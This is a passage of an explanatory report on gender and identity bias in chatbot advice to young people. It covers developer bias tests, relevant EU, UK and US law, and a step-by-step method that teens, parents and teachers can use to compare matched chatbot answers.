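Users sometimes mention their identity because they want advice that takes it into account, but this doesn't justify every change a model makes in response. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions such as whether to go on a date or stay at home. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found this caution supportive, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep people from meeting their social needs. A better answer might ask what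 worries the user about the date, or suggest a quieter place to meet, without assuming that an autistic person would rather stay at home.

The second condition could let stereotypes back in, because group averages are also facts about the world. On average, women request lower salaries than men, but that isn't a reason to advise a particular woman to request less. A fact should meet the condition only if it affects the user's own options or risks, as a scholarship she can apply for does. A group's average risk can sometimes justify an extra warning, but it shouldn't remove an option or lower a target.

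Demir and colleagues use a similar distinction. They let identity change the answer when it alters a health or risk assessment, when the request concerns a resource that differs between groups, when the answer must list different people, or when one version of the question would be factually impossible. By these rules, 67% of their pairs should get the same advice and 15% should get different advice. In the other 18%, such as advice before a blind date, either approach is acceptable. Their judges could give a high score for using identity well only if they named the specific claim or recommendation that made the answer better than one that ignored identity. Repeating the user's identity or changing the pronouns didn't count.

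The girl choosing a degree should therefore get the same list of subjects as a boy with the same marks and interests, and the chatbot can also tell her about the scholarship. Often it doesn't need to know her gender, because it can tell everyone that the scholarship exists and who can apply. This makes the answer slightly longer for the boy, but it also reaches girls who never mention their gender.

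Training a model to make this distinction is still difficult. When Demir and colleagues applied their correction only to the pairs that should get the same advice, the model's answers to requests where identity matters did not get worse. But on a separate multiple-choice test, it did worse than the ordinarily trained model when the right answer was to treat two groups differently.

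## Safeguards for young users who cannot see the comparison

A user who sees only her own answer can't notice a pattern of bias across users, so she can't complain about it. The main duty to check for it therefore belongs to the companies that run chatbots, and after them to the schools, careers services and regulators that could demand the results.

Cost is a poor reason not to check for biased advice, since Staab and colleagues could test another model with their questions for around $8 per trait. Outsiders can run such tests too, but developers can most easily test the chatbot as a teenager uses it, with its standing instructions, age settings and memory.

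Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses, but that it's possible to specify the process its makers should follow. They separate the obligations of the company that provides a system from those of the organisation that deploys it. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. A school that buys a careers chatbot built on someone else's model is a deployer, and it knows things the provider may not, such as which courses its pupils can take.

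### What developers test

OpenAI's name test, described earlier, is the closest of the developers' published tests to an audit of advice. The example request in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is "Write a fairytale." The company combines the results into one score per model, so a reader can't tell whether career advice does better or worse than fairy tales. The test varies the user's name but not their age.

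OpenAI runs separate tests for users under 18, but those reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't cover stereotyped advice. They cover sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. The card also has no section on bias like the one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI may still run the name test, but the card gives no score to compare with the older ones.

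An improvement in these safety scores could hide a difference between girls and boys. Eating disorders were among the areas where Astra improved most, but the card doesn't report results by gender. If ChatGPT became much better at warning girls and no better at warning boys, the overall score would still rise. Plan International found that ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys, which is a good reason to publish separate scores for each.

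Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists three tests of bias and integrity, covering political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In the last of these, a model reads a short scenario about two people and answers a question such as which one is bad at maths. The aim is to see whether the model relies on a stereotype when the scenario doesn't contain the answer. This tests a model's assumptions about other people, not its advice to the person asking. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on bias and child safety.

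Developers run large tests for political bias. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes one with 500 prompts. These companies could easily run a test of the same size on advice about studying, first jobs, relationships and money.

This test would also be easier to run now than a year ago. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI now automatically moves users to a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates they are under 18. OpenAI could send matched requests through that version and publish the gap for each topic. It should also test the adult version with teenage personas, because any system that estimates age will classify some 17-year-olds as adults. Invented personas would be enough for both tests, so the company wouldn't need to collect more data about real children.

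### Schools and careers services

UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026) reports that 51% of 2,018 British children surveyed, aged 8 to 17, wanted more lessons on using AI safely and responsibly. Only 13% of parents knew where to get advice if they were worried about their child's use of AI.

Telling children to ask an adult helps only some of them. In the same survey, 74% said they would talk to a parent or carer if AI worried them, but 14% used AI to talk about things they felt they couldn't discuss with anyone else. In New Zealand, Netsafe found that only a third of its older respondents would seek help from an adult if something went wrong. These results don't conflict, because the questions and samples differ. Both surveys covered problems that a young person has noticed, and young people usually don't notice biased advice.

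Careers advisers are better placed to help because they can look for options the chatbot left out. If a pupil brings in a chatbot's list of degrees, the adviser can ask what else her marks would allow before discussing the list. Schools in England should already be challenging stereotypes about jobs under the statutory careers guidance, so this would fit into their existing work.

These surveys show that pupils want lessons, but they don't show whether lessons would help them detect bias. Warning people about biased AI has had mixed results, which is a reason for caution. A trial could show pupils a mix of biased and fair answers before and after a lesson and ask which they would question. It would have to count both the biased answers they missed and the fair ones they questioned, because a lesson that taught pupils to distrust everything would help them catch more biased answers but also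 make them reject more fair ones. It might be more useful to measure whether pupils ask for more options after the lesson.

### Showing users the other answer

A chatbot could make the comparison for the user. When a girl asks what to study, the software could also send the model the same request with her gender changed or removed, then show her any options that appear only in the second answer.

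A single extra answer would be a poor guide to bias. Running each version ten times would give a better picture but would take about 20 times as much computing as one ordinary answer. Combining a few lists and presenting them as "other courses that fit your marks" would take less computing. This label doesn't mention bias, so it doesn't matter whether chance or a stereotype kept a course off the first list. It also avoids presenting engineering as the boys' answer, which could reinforce the stereotype the comparison was meant to correct.

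A chatbot could also state which personal details shaped its reply. Software can reliably list the details it supplied to the model, such as a saved note that the user's mother is a cleaner. It is harder to tell whether the note changed the advice, because the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks showed that a model's own reasoning isn't a dependable guide. The software would have to delete the note, ask again several times and compare the answers with and without it.

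None of the experiments described earlier showed users either kind of display. Many users might ignore the extra options, especially since people in some studies preferred stereotyped recommendations to corrected ones.

### Does the law cover advice?

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by their intended use. Annex III lists systems that decide who gets into a school or university, assess what level of education someone should receive there, select job applicants, or judge whether a person is creditworthy. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because a student asks it about careers, but the same model could if a college used it to choose applicants. Its provider would have to examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and consider whether the system could harm people under 18.

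Other parts of the Act apply to ordinary chatbots but are poorly suited to this problem. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to show such harm from a list of degrees that mentions engineering slightly less often. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, which it defines broadly enough to include some effects on fundamental rights. This requirement may be more promising because it covers effects on a whole population and doesn't depend on one user proving harm.

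Discrimination law covers guidance more directly than the AI Act does. The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women prohibits sex discrimination in access to vocational guidance, in both the public and private sectors. Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to services offered to the public and lists vocational guidance among the employment services it covers. A company selling a careers chatbot that gave girls worse guidance could therefore plausibly break the law, even if it made no decisions about them. It is less clear whether a general chatbot provides "vocational guidance" when a user happens to ask about jobs, or whether suggesting different courses counts as less favourable treatment.

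In the United States, the main federal discrimination laws apply to particular institutions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors. A chatbot that tells a woman what salary to request is not obviously any of these. Title IX regulations prohibit schools that receive federal money from discriminating by sex when they counsel students. A school that made a biased chatbot part of its counselling could therefore be liable for the chatbot's advice, but a pupil who got the same advice at home would not have that protection.

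Even where the law applies, the user still sees only her own answer, while a claim of direct discrimination compares her treatment with how the provider treated, or would have treated, a man in the same position. In Britain, once she produces facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the provider has to show that it didn't discriminate. A good audit might supply those facts, though an average difference between the answers given to women and men doesn't establish that her own answer would have been different if she were a man.

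### UNICEF's guidance and the OECD's listing

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in December 2025, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. They include non-discrimination and fairness, transparency and accountability, and protection of children's data. The guidance is not legally binding, but a school or government department buying a chatbot could apply the fairness requirement by making the contract conditional on the chatbot passing a matched test of its advice to girls and boys.

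The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of harm involving AI. One entry, *AI Language Models Reinforce Gender Stereotypes and Inequality Among Young Women*, covers the LLYC study. It classifies the findings as an "incident" (harm that has happened) rather than a "hazard" (harm that could happen). The page marks both the summary and the reasons for this classification as AI-generated, and carries a disclaimer that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

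The listing shows that the monitor picked up coverage of the study, but it isn't evidence that anyone at the OECD checked the results. It repeats the claim that models label young women "fragile", which rests on profiles that weren't comparable. The "incident" label also overstates the evidence, because LLYC recorded what models wrote to invented users and couldn't observe harm to real ones. The entry relies on LLYC's study, so citing it doesn't add a second source for the findings.

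### A check that users can run

One pair of chats proves very little about whether a model is biased. The invented model from earlier recommends engineering in 30% of answers to a boy and 21% of answers to a girl. If someone asks it once as a boy and once as a girl, there is about a 24% chance that it will recommend engineering only to the boy, and about a 15% chance that it will recommend it only to the girl. An unbiased model that recommends engineering in 25.5% of answers to either would recommend it only to the boy about 19% of the time, so seeing that result once barely helps to tell the two models apart.

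A reader aged 16 can do better in about half an hour:

1. Write one question that includes your expected marks, your interests and any limits, such as needing to live at home. Ask for ten options.
2. Open a new chat with memory switched off, add "I'm a girl" and save the answer. Repeat this five times, in a new chat each time.
3. Do the same with "I'm a boy", and change nothing else.
4. Go through all ten lists for options you hadn't considered, and look into any that suit you, whichever version they came from.

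The last step is worthwhile even if the model is unbiased, because more answers produce more ideas. Testing for bias takes more care. It helps to choose one option to count before starting, since something will nearly always look uneven if you search every list for it. If engineering appears in four of the boy's lists and none of the girl's, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 5% of the time. A split of three to one is almost no evidence of bias, because chance would produce one at least that uneven about half of the time. Similar counts don't show that the model is fair either, since ten chats can reveal only a very large gap.

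The same method works for other questions. For a salary, a user can write down the five figures from each version and compare them with published pay data for the job. For a quarrel with a boyfriend or girlfriend, they can swap both people's genders and compare how much blame each answer places on the user.

A parent can help most by looking at the question with the child:

1. Before opening the chatbot, write down what you would suggest to a son and to a daughter with these marks. Parents have stereotypes too.
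2. Run both versions several times on the child's account, because an adult's account may give different answers.
3. Ask which options were new to the child, and take those to a careers adviser or to someone who does the job.

A teacher has the advantage of numbers:

1. Invent a student, so that no pupil has to share personal details, and agree on one thing to count.
2. Have each pupil send the request once as a girl and once as a boy, in separate new chats.
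3. Hide the student's gender on the saved answers, swap them around the class and count.
4. Reveal the genders and compare the totals.

A class of 30 would collect 30 answers for each version, which is probably enough to detect a gap as wide as 60% against 20%, but the class would usually miss a gap of 30% against 21%. Pupils could see how sample size matters by comparing their own pair of answers with the class total. If the class finds a large gap, the teacher can repeat the exercise with another group and send both sets of results to the developer, which can run the same request thousands of times.
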